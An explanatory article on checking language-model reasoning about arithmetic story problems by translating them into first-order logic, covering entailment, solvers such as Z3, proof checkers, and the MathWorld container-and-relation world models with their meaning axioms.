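# Checking language-model reasoning with first-order logic and natural-deduction proofs

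## Story problems, first-order logic and the idea of checking a proof

Language models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer an arithmetic problem. One way to check that reasoning is to translate the problem into first-order logic, a formal language with exact rules of inference, and test whether each step follows from what the problem states. Story problems are a common test case for this method. They are short texts that describe how much of something people or things have and then ask for one of the amounts. They are simple enough to translate fully into a formal language.

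In one story problem, Alice has 3 apples and Bob has 2 more apples than Alice. The question is how many apples Bob has, and the answer is 5. *MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to illustrate one of its rules of inference.

Suppose a story says that Alice has 3 apples and Bob has 2 more than Alice, and a model is asked how many Bob has. It answers that Bob has 2 apples, that Alice and Bob together have 3 + 2 = 5, and that Bob therefore has 5. The final number is right, but every step contains an error. The first misreads "2 more than Alice" as "2", the second gives the wrong total (they have 8 together), and the third treats that total as Bob's count. A test that compares only the final number with an answer key would count this solution as correct. If the question were how many apples they have together, the same misreading would again give 5, which would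 be wrong. *World Models for Math Story Problems* (Opedal, Stoehr and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that correct final answers can mask misunderstandings. It found that GPT-3, an early large language model, often failed intermediate questions about stories whose final question it had answered correctly.

### The language of first-order logic

First-order logic describes a collection of objects called the domain. For a story problem, the domain might contain people, apples, sets of apples and numbers. Names such as Alice pick out particular objects, while variables such as x and y can stand for any object. A predicate expresses a property of one object or a relation among several. For example, Apple(x) means that x is an apple, and Owner(x, Alice) means that Alice is the owner of x. Many versions also have function symbols, which build longer names out of shorter ones, so that "3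 + 2" is another name for 5. An equals sign between two names means that they stand for the same object.

Larger formulas come from combining smaller ones with a handful of logical words. The last two in this table are the quantifiers.

| Symbol | Reading | Example | Meaning of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬ | not | ¬Red(x) | x is not red |
| ∧ | and | Apple(x) ∧ Red(x) | x is a red apple |
| ∨ | or | Red(x) ∨ Green(x) | x is red or green, or both |
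| → | if … then | Apple(x) → Fruit(x) | if x is an apple, then x is a fruit |
| ∀ | for all | ∀x (Apple(x) → Fruit(x)) | every apple is a fruit |
| ∃ | there is | ∃x (Apple(x) ∧ Red(x)) | some apple is red |

An if-then statement in logic is weaker than one in everyday speech. It is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so "if Alice has 50 apples, then Bob has none" is true in a story where Alice has 3.

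Even short sentences take some care to translate. "Every apple is a fruit" needs if-then inside the quantifier. With "and" instead, the formula would mean that everything in the domain, Alice included, is both an apple and a fruit. "Some apple is red" needs "and", because ∃x (Apple(x) → Red(x)) is true whenever the domain contains anything that is not an apple. The translator also has to use parentheses to settle groupings that English leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy". If John is unmarried and Joe is crazy, the sentence is true on one grouping and false on the other.

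Numbers are more awkward. With only the symbols in the table and the equals sign, "Alice has at least 3 apples" takes three variables, one for each apple, and three clauses to the effect that no two of them are the same apple. One of the story problems in Opedal and colleagues gives a character 232 balloons, which would take 232 variables and 26,796 such clauses. Their formalism, MathWorld, instead treats the whole collection as an object with a size. "Alice has 3 apples" then becomes

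∃v (Owner(v, Alice) ∧ Measure(v, 3) ∧ ∀x∈v Apple(x))

In words: there is a collection v, Alice is its owner, its size is 3, and everything in it is an apple.

### Entailment, proof, soundness and consistency

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation where all the premises are true. For example, "every apple is a fruit" and "this is an apple" entail "this is a fruit". "Alice has 3 apples" and "Bob has more apples than Alice" do not entail "Bob has 5 apples", because Bob might have 4, and one counterexample refutes an entailment.

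Logicians take "every situation" very broadly. A situation consists of a domain, an object for each name and a set of objects (or pairs, or triples) for each predicate. These sets need not match the English words that the predicates resemble, so Apple could be true of bicycles. The formulas for the two sentences about Alice and Bob therefore do not by themselves entail that Bob has 5 apples, because in some situations the predicate for "more than" has nothing to do with quantity. To exclude those situations, someone has to add a formula for the rule that when one collection exceeds another by r, the size of the smaller plus r equals the size of the larger. A general formula like this, which fixes what a predicate implies, is called a meaning axiom.

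A proof is a finite series of formulas in which each one is either a premise or the result of applying a rule to earlier ones. For example, one rule lets us derive "this is a fruit" from "if this is an apple, then it is a fruit" and "this is an apple". The rules depend only on the shape of the formulas, so a program can apply them without any information about apples. Gerhard Gentzen set out natural deduction in a paper that *MathGAP* dates to 1935 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) dates to 1934. Stanisław Jaśkowski independently published a similar system in 1934. Natural deduction builds proofs from small rules for each logical word, typically one that introduces the word and one that eliminates it.

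Rules of proof are sound when they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A rule that led from "if this is an apple, then it is a fruit" and "this is a fruit" to "this is an apple" would be unsound, since the fruit might be a pear. The standard rules of first-order logic are sound. They are also complete, which means that every conclusion the premises entail has a proof. But sound rules can still lead from false premises to a false conclusion. If a translator writes that Alice has 4 apples when she has 3 in the text, the conclusion that Bob has 6 will be wrong even though every step of the proof is correct.

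A set of formulas is consistent when no contradiction follows from it. "Alice has 3 apples" and "Alice does not have 3 apples" are inconsistent. Translating a story problem into logic can easily introduce contradictions because stories describe change. If Alice starts with 3 apples and gives one away, a translation that leaves out time gives her collection of apples two sizes, 3 and 2.

This matters because inconsistent premises entail everything. Premises entail a conclusion if no situation makes them all true and the conclusion false, and no situation makes inconsistent premises all true. A proof can also derive any conclusion from them. Take the premises "Alice has 3 apples" and "Alice does not have 3 apples". The first implies that Alice has 3 apples or Bob has 900, because an "or" formula needs only one true part. The second rules out the part about Alice, so Bob has 900 apples. The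 same argument works with any other sentence in place of the one about Bob. Some logicians reject this pattern of argument because the conclusion can be irrelevant to the premises, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but programs that check proofs and test entailment generally allow it. An automatic test of whether a step follows will therefore pass every step, right or wrong, if the premises contain a contradiction.

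### Solvers and proof checkers

A solver is a program that tests entailment or consistency. One of the best known is Z3, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2006. Z3 belongs to a family of solvers that test first-order formulas in which some symbols, such as those for integers and addition, have a fixed meaning. *Proofs in Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, by Barrett, de Moura and Fontaine, describes this family. According to the guide *Z3 API in Python*, Z3 returns one of three results for a set of formulas: "sat" if some assignment of values makes them all true, "unsat" if none does, and "unknown" if Z3 fails to determine which. No solver can avoid the third result in every case, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide every question of first-order entailment.

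To find out whether a conclusion follows, the user enters the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If the result is "unsat", no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, which is the definition of entailment. For example, let a be the number of apples Alice has and b the number Bob has. The problem gives a = 3 and b = a + 2. Adding b ≠ 5 makes the set unsatisfiable, so b = 5 follows.

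The first step of the flawed solution from the beginning, b = 2, fails this test. It does not follow from the problem, because the problem's two equations are satisfiable together with b ≠ 2 (a is 3 and b is 5). It also contradicts the problem, which is a more serious fault, because the two equations are unsatisfiable together with b = 2. The second step, a + b = 5, fails in both ways too. The third step, b = 5, passes because it follows from the problem, even though the model's stated reason for it is worthless.

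The result therefore depends heavily on which claims count as premises. If the solver tests each step against the problem alone, it passes the last step and fails the other two. If the tester adds each of the model's steps to the premises without testing it first, b = 2 makes the premises inconsistent, and the solver passes every later step. If the premises for the last step are only the claims the model used to reach it (a = 3, b = 2 and a + b = 5), that step, b = 5, fails.

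Solvers also differ in the results they report. In *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates English sentences into formulas, and a solver called Prover9 labels the conclusion True, False or Uncertain. One of the paper's examples has the premises "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge" and "Harry read the book 'Walden'". Prover9 labelled "Harry gains knowledge" Uncertain because a solver uses only the formulas, and these did not state that Harry is a person (nor, as printed, that *Walden* is a book).

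Unlike a solver, a proof checker takes a proof that someone has already written and accepts it only if every step is an instance of an allowed rule. No rule leads from "Alice and Bob together have 5 apples" to "Bob has 5 apples", so a checker would reject that step in the flawed solution, even though the conclusion is true and a solver can confirm that it follows from the problem. A model that writes only "3 + 2 = 5, so Bob has 5 apples" has reasoned correctly, but a strict checker rejects this solution too because it skips steps. A rejection shows that the written proof is faulty or incomplete, but not whether the conclusion is true.

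Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a proof checker can be a small program. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's description of the ideal, in which a proof may run to several megabytes but the program that verifies it only has to check whether the proof follows a small number of logical rules. Anyone who doubts the result can run the proof through a second checker. De Moura's later system Lean, which many mathematicians now use, follows this plan. Elaborate automation helps the user find a proof, and a minimal core called the kernel only checks it.

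Solvers are far more complicated, which is a reason to doubt them. One remedy is to have the solver write out a proof whenever it returns "unsat" and pass that proof to a separate checker. *Proof Reconstruction for Z3 in Isabelle/HOL* describes this setup with the proof assistant Isabelle as the checker, and mentions that proofs from Z3 had already helped to expose bugs in the solver. Even a perfect checker cannot correct bad premises, though. The course page *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* notes that an inconsistent set of axioms "proves too much no matter how elegant the software is".

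### From text to proof

Someone has to turn a story problem into formulas before a solver or a checker can work on it. Opedal and colleagues do this by way of a world model, which here means an explicit formal description of the situation in a text. Anyone can read and correct this description. In much of AI research, "world model" instead means a representation of the world inside a neural network, which researchers have to infer from the network's behavior or internal activity. The literature on story problems does not always keep the two meanings separate. The MathWorld paper calls its graphs world models, but Opedal and colleagues also write that GPT-3 may not be "accurately building world models", referring to something inside the network.

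The whole chain has four stages, and the example about Alice and Bob passes through them as follows.

1. The text is the two sentences and the question.
2. The world model records that Alice has 3 apples, that Bob has an unknown number, and that the difference is 2. In the notation of *MathGAP* this is a list of logical forms, one for each sentence: cont(Alice, 3, apple), comp(Bob, Alice, 2, apple) and, for the question, cont(Bob, q, apple), where q marks the missing number.
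3. The formulas express the same content in first-order logic. The first sentence becomes the formula for Alice's collection given earlier, and the second becomes a longer one that links Bob's collection to hers. The meaning axioms come in at this stage.
4. The proof leads from the formulas to the conclusion that Bob has 5 apples. In *MathGAP* a single arithmetic rule covers the distance, and Opedal and colleagues show that the rule breaks down in turn into the small steps of natural deduction.

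The step from the text to the world model carries more risk of error than the later steps because it depends on understanding English. After that, a fixed procedure converts the MathWorld graph into formulas, and a proof checker can inspect every line of the proof. According to the encyclopedia entry *First-Order Logic*, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz first proposed separating the translation of an argument from the testing of it, in the 1680s. This separation now affects how mathematicians read proofs by AI systems. In the interview *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning* (Gigante, 2026), de Moura recalls that in December 2025 Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, solved a problem of Paul Erdős that had been open for more than 30 years. The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed the result within days. Because a program had already verified the proof, Tao only had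 to check that the formal statement matched the conjecture.

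## World models made of containers and relations

A world model in MathWorld is a graph of nodes joined by arrows. Each node, called a container, represents how much of one kind of thing one owner has at one time. Each arrow represents a relation between two containers, such as "Bob has 2 more apples than Alice". The relations provide the equations used to solve the problem. Opedal and colleagues hired annotators to build graphs for 1,019 English story problems.

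### What a container records

A container has up to five properties. In this table, "Alice has 5 liters of cold water" serves as the example.

| Property | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | the owner | Alice |
| Entity | the kind of thing | water |
| Quantity | a number, or a variable if the number is unknown | 5 |
| Attribute (optional) | a modifier, often an adjective | cold |
| Unit (optional for things one can count) | the unit of measurement | liter |

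The owner can be a person, a school or a park, and if the text names no owner, the label is "World". The entity does not have to appear in the sentence either. For example, "Will had 83 dollars" gives a container with the entity money and the unit dollar. Annotators reduce "apples" to "apple" in the entity, but they leave labels unchanged because "friend" and "friends" may be different owners in the same story.

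A container's structure consists of all its properties except the quantity. Two containers with the same structure usually describe the same possession at different times, such as Will's money before and after he goes shopping. The graph also has a reference variable, which marks the unknown quantity that answers the question.

### The four relations and their equations

Every relation is an arrow from a source container to a target container, and the equation depends on which is which. In the table, q is the quantity attached to the arrow itself.

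| Relation | Source | Target | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | what an owner holds before an event | what the same owner holds afterwards | source + q = target for the recipient; source − q = target for the sender |
| Rate | the amount being divided up | the number of shares | source ÷ q = target |
| Comparison | the amount that the text compares to | the amount that results | source + q = target, or source × q = target |
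| Part-whole | one part | the whole | all the sources together = target |

If a school cafeteria has 14 apples, uses 13 for lunch and then buys 49 more, the graph has two transfers, with the cafeteria as sender in the first and recipient in the second. The graph is a row of three containers with the quantities 14, x₁ and x₂. Its equations are 14 − 13 = x₁ and x₁ + 49 = x₂, so the cafeteria ends up with 50 apples. A gift between two people changes both of their holdings, so it takes two arrows. If Alice has 7 apples, Bob has 4 and Alice gives him 3, one arrow goes from Alice's 7 apples to her 4, and the other goes from Bob's 4 to his 7. Both arrows have the same properties, with a quantity of 3 apples, Alice as sender and Bob as recipient.

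In one rate problem, the town of Lansing has 25 elementary schools with 247 students in each. The source is the unknown number of students, the target is the 25 schools, and the arrow is labeled 247. The equation is x₁ ÷ 247 = 25, so Lansing has 6,175 elementary students. If the arrow pointed the other way, the graph would describe 247 schools per student, and the answer would be about 0.1 students.

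James has 232 balloons and Amy has 101, and the question is how many more James has. This is a comparison, with Amy's container as the source because the difference is added to her balloons to reach James's number. The equation is 101 + x₁ = 232, so x₁ = 131. The reference variable points to the arrow because the unknown belongs to the arrow rather than a container. Comparisons can also be multiplicative, as in "Alice is twice as old as Bob", where Bob's age is the source and the arrow's value is 2.

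The balloon equation contains a plus sign, although most people would solve it by subtracting. A relation describes the situation without specifying which operation will produce the answer. When Opedal and colleagues wrote their graphs out as text for language models, they renamed additive comparisons "difference" and multiplicative ones "explicit", because the words "add" and "times" might have looked like instructions for solving the problem.

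Gavin has 23 shirts, of which 6 are blue and the rest are green. The part-whole relation represents this with two arrows to the container for all the shirts, one from the blue shirts and one from the green shirts. One arrow alone gives no equation, because the sum needs every part. Together, the two arrows give 6 + x₁ = 23, where x₁ is the number of green shirts, so Gavin has 17 green shirts.

Gavin's equation has the same form as the one for the balloons, but the blue shirts are among Gavin's 23 shirts, while Amy's balloons are not among James's 232. Translating the stories directly into equations would lose this difference, but the graph keeps it. The difference matters for checking a model's reasoning because "Amy's balloons are some of James's balloons" is a mistake even if the arithmetic after it is right.

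### Building a graph sentence by sentence

The graph grows as the story goes on. In one problem in Opedal and colleagues, Will has 83 dollars, spends 47 of them on a game and wonders how many 4-dollar toys he could buy with the rest.

| Part of the text | What it adds to the graph | New equation |
|---|---|---|
| Will has 83 dollars | a container for Will's money, with quantity 83 | none |
| He spends 47 dollars | a container for Will's money, with quantity x₁, and a transfer of 47 with Will as sender | 83 − 47 = x₁ |
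| How many 4-dollar toys could he buy? | a container for Will's toys, with quantity x₂, and a rate of 4 from the money to the toys; x₂ becomes the reference variable | x₁ ÷ 4 = x₂ |

Each part of the text also has a logical form, a line of text that records what it adds. Under the conventions of Opedal and colleagues, the Will problem has these four:

1. container(Will, 83, money, none, dollar)
2. transfer(none, Will, 47, money, none, dollar)
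3. container(Will, x₂, toy, none, none)
4. rate(Will, 4, money, none, dollar, toy, none, none)

The word "none" marks a missing property. For example, the transfer's recipient is "none" because the story does not mention who sold the game. MathGAP uses a shorter notation for the same idea, with forms such as cont(Alice, 3, apple).

No line mentions the container for the money Will has left, because the story never states that amount. The program that turns logical forms into a graph creates this container when it reaches the transfer. When it then reads the rate, which refers to Will's money in dollars, two containers fit that description: the original 83 dollars and the remainder x₁. The program chooses the newer one. That choice is right in this story, and Opedal and colleagues report that it usually is. If the program had chosen the older container, the equation would have been 83 ÷ 4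 = x₂, giving an answer of 20.75 toys.

### Solving the equations

Opedal and colleagues call the program that finds the answer a reasoner. It contains no language model and always gives the same result for the same graph. It collects the equations from the relations and then looks for the value of the reference variable as follows.

1. Find the equations that contain the wanted variable, and start with the one that has the fewest unknowns.
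2. If the wanted variable is the only unknown, solve the equation.
3. Otherwise, set this equation aside and apply the whole procedure to its other unknowns.
4. Put the values found into the equation and solve it.

In the Will problem, the variable to solve for is x₂. It occurs only in x₁ ÷ 4 = x₂, which has another unknown, x₁. The reasoner sets this equation aside and looks for x₁ elsewhere. It finds 83 − 47 = x₁, so x₁ is 36. It then returns to the first equation, and 36 ÷ 4 gives 9 toys.

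Setting equations aside keeps the program from looping, but it also prevents it from solving simultaneous equations. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher distributes 4 candies to two students who had none before, and Student A ends up with 2 more than Student B. If a and b are their shares, then a + b = 4 and b + 2 = a. The reasoner needs b to find a from either equation, and it needs a to find b from the other. Trial and error is enough to show that Student A has 3 candies, and a solver such as Z3 would easily solve the two equations. The weakness is in the reasoner, not the graphs. Opedal and colleagues acknowledge that their program fails on systems of this kind, but they preferred it to Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, because it is faster. That seems a small gain for stories with two or three equations.

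### Faithful, complete and correct graphs

Opedal and colleagues use three words to evaluate a graph. A graph is faithful if it represents the meaning of the text, as far as containers and relations can. It is complete if its equations are enough to find the reference variable. A complete graph is correct if the value it yields is the right answer to the problem. (In other research on language models, "faithful" usually describes a chain of thought that reflects how the model really reached its answer, which is a separate matter.)

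A graph can be complete and still misrepresent the problem. Suppose a translator swaps sender and recipient in the Will problem, a kind of mistake that Opedal and colleagues found in their automatic translations. Will now gains 47 dollars, has 130 and can buy 32.5 toys. The reasoner has solved the equations correctly, but they describe a different problem. Children make the same kind of error. In *The role of understanding in solving word problems*, Cummins, Kintsch and colleagues (1988) found that the wrong answers in their experiments were correct solutions to the problems as the children had misunderstood them.

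A graph can also be faithful without being complete. In one problem, James eats 22 carrot sticks before dinner and 15 more after it, and the question is how many he ate. One natural graph represents each round of eating as a transfer away from James. It has three unknown quantities, one per container, but only two equations, so the reasoner finds no answer. The graph becomes complete if we assume James had none left at the end, in which case he started with 37 and ate them all, but this is not in the story. A part-whole graph does not need this assumption because it represents the 22 and 15 sticks as parts of the total he ate.

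Another reason part-whole problems are often incomplete is that the text leaves out facts most readers know. If a story gives the numbers of tables and chairs and its question is about furniture, the reader has to know that tables and chairs are furniture. The annotators recorded only what was explicit in the text, so some of their graphs are incomplete by design.

Graphs that are correct but unfaithful cause the most trouble for anyone who wants to check reasoning. In the example of Gavin's shirts, the translator might write that Gavin had 23 shirts and gave 6 away. The equation would still be 23 − 6 = x₁ and the answer would still be 17. The mistake shows only if we ask a different question, such as how many shirts Gavin has at the end of the story. The faithful graph gives 23 and the unfaithful one gives 17. Opedal and colleagues ran the reasoner on their annotators' graphs to catch mistakes,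 but a graph like this one would have passed that test.

### Where the ideas came from

Much of MathWorld comes from psychological research on how children solve story problems. In the early 1980s, Riley, Greeno and Heller divided simple addition and subtraction problems into three types. In change problems someone gains or loses something, in combine problems two amounts make up a total, and in compare problems one amount exceeds another. These correspond to transfer, part-whole and additive comparison in MathWorld.

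James Greeno then worked with the psychologist Walter Kintsch on how readers get from the text to the arithmetic. In *Comprehending Word Arithmetic Problems*, Kintsch (1983) described two representations that readers build in parallel. The text base represents what the sentences state. The problem representation, which Kintsch also called a situational model, keeps only what is needed for the arithmetic: sets of objects, their owners, their sizes and their roles. It can also contain facts that the text doesn't state. If Joe has 3 marbles, Tom has 5 and the question is how many they have altogether, the reader infers that the two sets are parts of the total. Kintsch pointed out that the text does not logically imply this, and that the inference is justified only because readers know what kind of text a story problem is. Part-whole relations in MathWorld often rest on the same kind of inference.

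Kintsch and Greeno published the full theory in 1985. Opedal and colleagues cite it as work on mental models, although *Semantic congruence in arithmetic* (2023) classes it as a schema theory and treats situation models as a separate approach. A schema here is a form with slots to fill in. Fletcher (1985), in *Understanding and solving arithmetic word problems*, turned the theory into a program called WORDPRO. Its basic schema closely resembles a container, with slots for the object, quantity, owner and time. Larger schemas link sets of objects by transfer, by part and whole, and by "more than" or "less than". WORDPRO solved all 14 types of problem that Fletcher designed it for, each requiring one addition or subtraction. But it could not read English and had to start from a list of propositions that already represented the meaning of the text.

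The word "container" comes from ARIS, a program that reads arithmetic problems in English. *Learning to Solve Arithmetic Word Problems with Verb Categorization* (Hosseini, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2014) describes how ARIS sorts verbs by their effect on what people have. In one problem, Liz has 9 black kittens, gives some to Joan and has 5 left. ARIS classifies "gave" as a transfer, writes the number Liz has left as 9 − x and sets it equal to 5, so Joan got 4 kittens. In ARIS the container is Liz herself, whereas in MathWorld it is her set of kittens, labeled "Liz".

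ARIS solved 77.7% of a collection of 395 addition and subtraction problems. When Hosseini and colleagues supplied the right verb categories by hand, it still failed on 63 of them. About 13% of these failures involved facts about parts and wholes, for example that a team that played 12 games and won 4 must have lost the other 8. Verbs of gaining and losing are little help with such problems, which need a part-whole relation. Opedal and colleagues took their set of relations from two later systems, by Mitra and Baral (2016) and by Roy and Roth (2018). Those systems already had such relations but used them to produce equations rather than a model of the whole story.

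The treatment of time has a separate origin in early AI research. *Situations, actions, and causal laws* (McCarthy, 1963) presented a formal theory of situations and the effects of actions, intended for the Advice Taker, a program that would decide what to do by reasoning. In the situation calculus that grew out of this work, a fact holds in a particular situation, and an action leads to a new one. This avoids the contradictions that come from leaving out time. MathWorld does the same by creating a new container after every transfer. Its graph shows the order of transfers with arrows but doesn't include dates or clock times.

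### What the graphs cannot express

MathWorld covers problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and its graphs cannot represent some of the sentences even in these problems. It has no negation, so it cannot express "Alice has no red apples left to give" as a denial, and no inequalities, so it cannot express "Bob has at least 5 apples". Opedal and colleagues left negation out because it is rare in story problems.

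A graph also cannot compare two transfers, as in "Alice gave away 3 more apples than Bob did". Comparison arrows can only connect containers, but the number of apples given away belongs to a transfer, which is itself an arrow. The formalism has trouble with several levels of nesting as well. A rate can express that each of Lansing's 25 schools has 247 students, but if Alice owns a house with a shelf that holds a 200-page book, the graph cannot represent the whole arrangement.

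A sentence that MathWorld does not cover gets an empty logical form, so the graph is the same as if the sentence were not in the story. This can mislead anyone who uses the graph to check a solution, because a step that relies on that sentence will seem unsupported even though the story supports it.

Containers also represent little besides possession, so wanting, needing and being able to buy something are all represented as having it. In one of the original problems, Mrs. Hilt needs 125 rocks for a border around her garden and has 64, and the question is how many more she needs. Opedal and colleagues gave the logical forms of this problem to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, and asked for a matching story. In the new story, Mrs. Hilt has 125 rocks, uses 64 and wants to know how many are left. The answer to both is 61, and Opedal and colleagues judged the new story faithful to the graph,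 so the graph apparently fits both stories. Similarly, the graph for the Will problem has a container of nine toys with Will as the owner, although the question is only how many he could afford.

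## Translating containers and measures into first-order logic

A formal proof has to start from formulas, so Opedal and colleagues give a procedure that converts any MathWorld graph into a single formula of first-order logic. Each container becomes a set with an owner and a size, and each transfer, rate or comparison becomes an object that links two of these sets. The formula and a list of meaning axioms together imply the equations that the graph yields.

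One axiom contains a small error that is easy to correct. Other stories reveal gaps that could make a checker reject a correct step or accept a wrong one. Opedal and colleagues do not discuss these gaps, and the repairs are not theirs.

### Sizes of sets

The formula Measure(x, m) means that the set x has size m. For things one can count, an axiom ties this size to the number of members, which mathematicians call the cardinality of the set:

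∀x ∀m (Measure(x, m) ∧ m ∈ {0, 1, …} ↔ Cardinality(x, m))

The double arrow means "if and only if". If x is a set of eight balloons, then Measure(x, 8) is true.

Another axiom lets us add sizes. In its formula, x ∩ y is the set of things in both x and y, x ∪ y is the set of things in at least one of them, and ∅ is the empty set.

∀x ∀y ∀a ∀b (x ∩ y = ∅ ∧ Measure(x, a) ∧ Measure(y, b) → Measure(x ∪ y, a + b))

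Gavin's 6 blue shirts and 17 green shirts make a set of 23 by the axiom for adding set sizes. This axiom applies only to sets with no members in common. If Alice has 3 red apples and 2 ripe ones, she may have fewer than 5 apples, because an apple can be both red and ripe.

Coffee has no members to count, so its size needs a unit. Opedal and colleagues write Measure(x, Quantity(10, Gram)) for 10 grams of coffee. They call Quantity a predicate, but it works as a function symbol, since Quantity(10, Gram) is the name of an amount. Amounts in the same unit add up, and other axioms convert between units:

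∀a ∀b ∀u (Quantity(a, u) + Quantity(b, u) = Quantity(a + b, u))

∀a (Quantity(a, Milliliter) = Quantity(a/1000, Liter))

With these we can add 250 milliliters of water to 1 liter and get 1.25 liters. They do not prevent one portion of coffee from weighing both 10 grams and 12 grams, however. A set has only one cardinality, so this problem does not arise for balloons. For amounts with units, a checker needs one more axiom:

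∀x ∀a ∀b ∀u (Measure(x, Quantity(a, u)) ∧ Measure(x, Quantity(b, u)) → a = b)

### From graph to formula

The formula for a graph starts with existential quantifiers, one for each container (v₁, v₂ and so on), one for each arrow other than a part-whole arrow (e₁, e₂ and so on) and one for each unknown number (u₁, u₂ and so on). The conditions on each container and each arrow follow, joined by "and".

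"Alice has 5 red apples" gives these conditions on a container v:

Owner(v, Alice) ∧ Measure(v, 5) ∧ ∀x∈v (Apple(x) ∧ Red(x))

"Alice has 5 liters of cold water" gives these:

Owner(v, Alice) ∧ Water(v) ∧ Cold(v) ∧ Measure(v, Quantity(5, Liter))

"Apple" and "red" apply to each member of the set, while "water" and "cold" apply to v as a whole. If a container lacks a property, the procedure leaves out the matching condition.

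The procedure chooses between these two patterns based on whether the entity is countable. This fails for "5 kilograms of apples". Apples are countable, so the procedure uses the first pattern, which has no place for a unit and produces a set of 5 apples. The choice should depend on whether the container has a unit.

The translation represents an arrow between containers as an object e, so that several properties can be attached to it. Source(e, v) and Target(e, w) mean that the arrow runs from container v to container w. Arg(e, r) links the arrow to a set r, whose role depends on the relation.

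| Relation | The set r | Condition on time |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | the things that change hands | Time(source) + 1 = Time(target) |
| Rate | a set of equal shares | Time(source) = Time(target) |
| Comparison | a set as large as the difference | Time(source) = Time(target) |

A transfer also has the conditions Sender(e, …) and Recipient(e, …) when the story identifies them. First-order logic has no arrows to show the order of transfers, so the formula includes explicit, numbered times. For example, the school cafeteria's three containers of apples have the times t, t + 1 and t + 2.

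For part-whole arrows, the procedure gathers all the parts of a whole into a set and adds one condition to the container for the whole. It does not turn these arrows into objects, because a single arrow gives no equation. For Gavin's shirts, the condition is PartWhole({v₁, v₂}, v₃), where v₁ holds the blue shirts, v₂ the green ones and v₃ all of them.

### The balloon problem in full

Opedal and colleagues print the complete formula for the problem that asks for the difference between James's 232 balloons and Amy's 101.

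| Part of the formula | In English |
|---|---|
| ∃v₁ ∃v₂ ∃e₁ ∃u₁ ( | There are sets v₁ and v₂, an object e₁ and a number u₁ such that |
| Owner(v₁, James) ∧ Measure(v₁, 232) ∧ ∀x∈v₁ Balloon(x) | James owns v₁, which has 232 members, all of them balloons; |
| ∧ Owner(v₂, Amy) ∧ Measure(v₂, 101) ∧ ∀x∈v₂ Balloon(x) | Amy owns v₂, which has 101 members, all of them balloons; |
| ∧ ComparisonAdd(e₁) | e₁ is an additive comparison; |
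| ∧ Source(e₁, v₂) ∧ Target(e₁, v₁) | it leads from Amy's balloons to James's; |
| ∧ Time(v₂) = Time(v₁) | both have their balloons at the same time; |
| ∧ ∃r (Arg(e₁, r) ∧ Measure(r, u₁) ∧ ∀x∈r Balloon(x))) | and the comparison has as its argument a set r of u₁ balloons. |

The formula means that James has a set of 232 balloons, Amy has a set of 101 balloons at the same time, and an additive comparison from Amy's set to James's has a set of u₁ balloons as its argument.

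The set r can be any 131 balloons, and the formula does not require anyone to own it. James's own balloons include that many, so a suitable set exists even though no particular 131 balloons are "the difference" between James and Amy.

The conversion loses one part of the problem, the question. The formula has no counterpart to the graph's reference variable and only asserts that some number u₁ exists, so a program has to record separately that u₁ is the number to find.

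The formula does not yet imply that u₁ is 131, because "ComparisonAdd" has no meaning to a solver until an axiom connects it to addition.

### Partitions and the equations

Most of the meaning axioms rely on partitions, which divide a set into pieces that do not overlap and leave nothing out. In the definition, ⋃x is the set of everything that belongs to at least one member of x.

∀x ∀y (Partition(x, y) ↔ ∀z∈x ∀z′∈x (z ≠ z′ → z ∩ z′ = ∅) ∧ y = ⋃x)

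**Part-whole.** PartWhole(X, v) is true if and only if Partition(X, v) is true. Gavin's sets of blue and green shirts therefore don't overlap, and together they contain all his shirts. By the axiom for adding sizes, 6 + u₁ = 23, so he has 17 green shirts. Under a separate axiom, the parts and the whole have the same time.

The definition also fails in a case that looks even simpler. Alice has 3 red apples and 3 green apples, and the question is how many she has in total. The formula uses a variable for each group, v₁ and v₂, but allows both to stand for the same set of three apples, each both red and green. In that case {v₁, v₂} has only one member, so no two different parts overlap, and the whole is a set of 3. The formula therefore doesn't imply that the total is 6. Gavin's problem avoids this only because 6 and 17 are different numbers, so the two groups can't be the same set. A checker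 needs the condition v₁ ∩ v₂ = ∅ for each pair of parts, or at least a rule that nothing is both red and green.

**Transfer.** If e is a transfer with source vₛ, target vₜ and argument r, then at least one of these formulas is true:

- for a recipient: ∃z (Owner(vₛ, z) ∧ Owner(vₜ, z) ∧ Recipient(e, z) ∧ Partition({r, vₛ}, vₜ))
- for a sender: ∃z (Owner(vₛ, z) ∧ Owner(vₜ, z) ∧ Sender(e, z) ∧ Partition({r, vₜ}, vₛ))

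When a quantity r is transferred, the recipient's new holdings equal the old ones plus r. For example, a cafeteria that has 1 apple and buys 49 ends up with 1 + 49 = 50. The sender's old holdings equal r plus whatever is left. If Will spends 47 of his 83 dollars and has u₁ left, then 47 + u₁ = 83, which is equivalent to the graph's equation 83 − 47 = x₁.

But the formula for Will's story identifies Will as the sender without specifying the recipient, so it allows a situation in which Will is also the recipient and ends up with 130 dollars. A strict test of entailment would therefore reject the correct step "Will has 36 dollars left". Two more axioms fix this by stating that a container has only one owner and that nobody is both sender and recipient of the same transfer. Opedal and colleagues do not have this problem when they solve stories, because their program takes its equations from the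 graph, not from the formula.

**Rate.** If e is a rate with source vₛ, target vₜ and argument r, then

Partition(r, vₛ) ∧ ∃m (Measure(r, m) ∧ Measure(vₜ, m))

Here r is a set whose members are sets. In the Lansing problem, r contains one group of students for each elementary school. The conditions on the arrow give each group 247 members, and the axiom makes the number of groups equal to the number of schools, 25. Adding the 25 group sizes together takes 24 additions and gives 25 × 247 = 6,175 students. In general, the source equals the rate times the target, which restates the equation source ÷ q = target.

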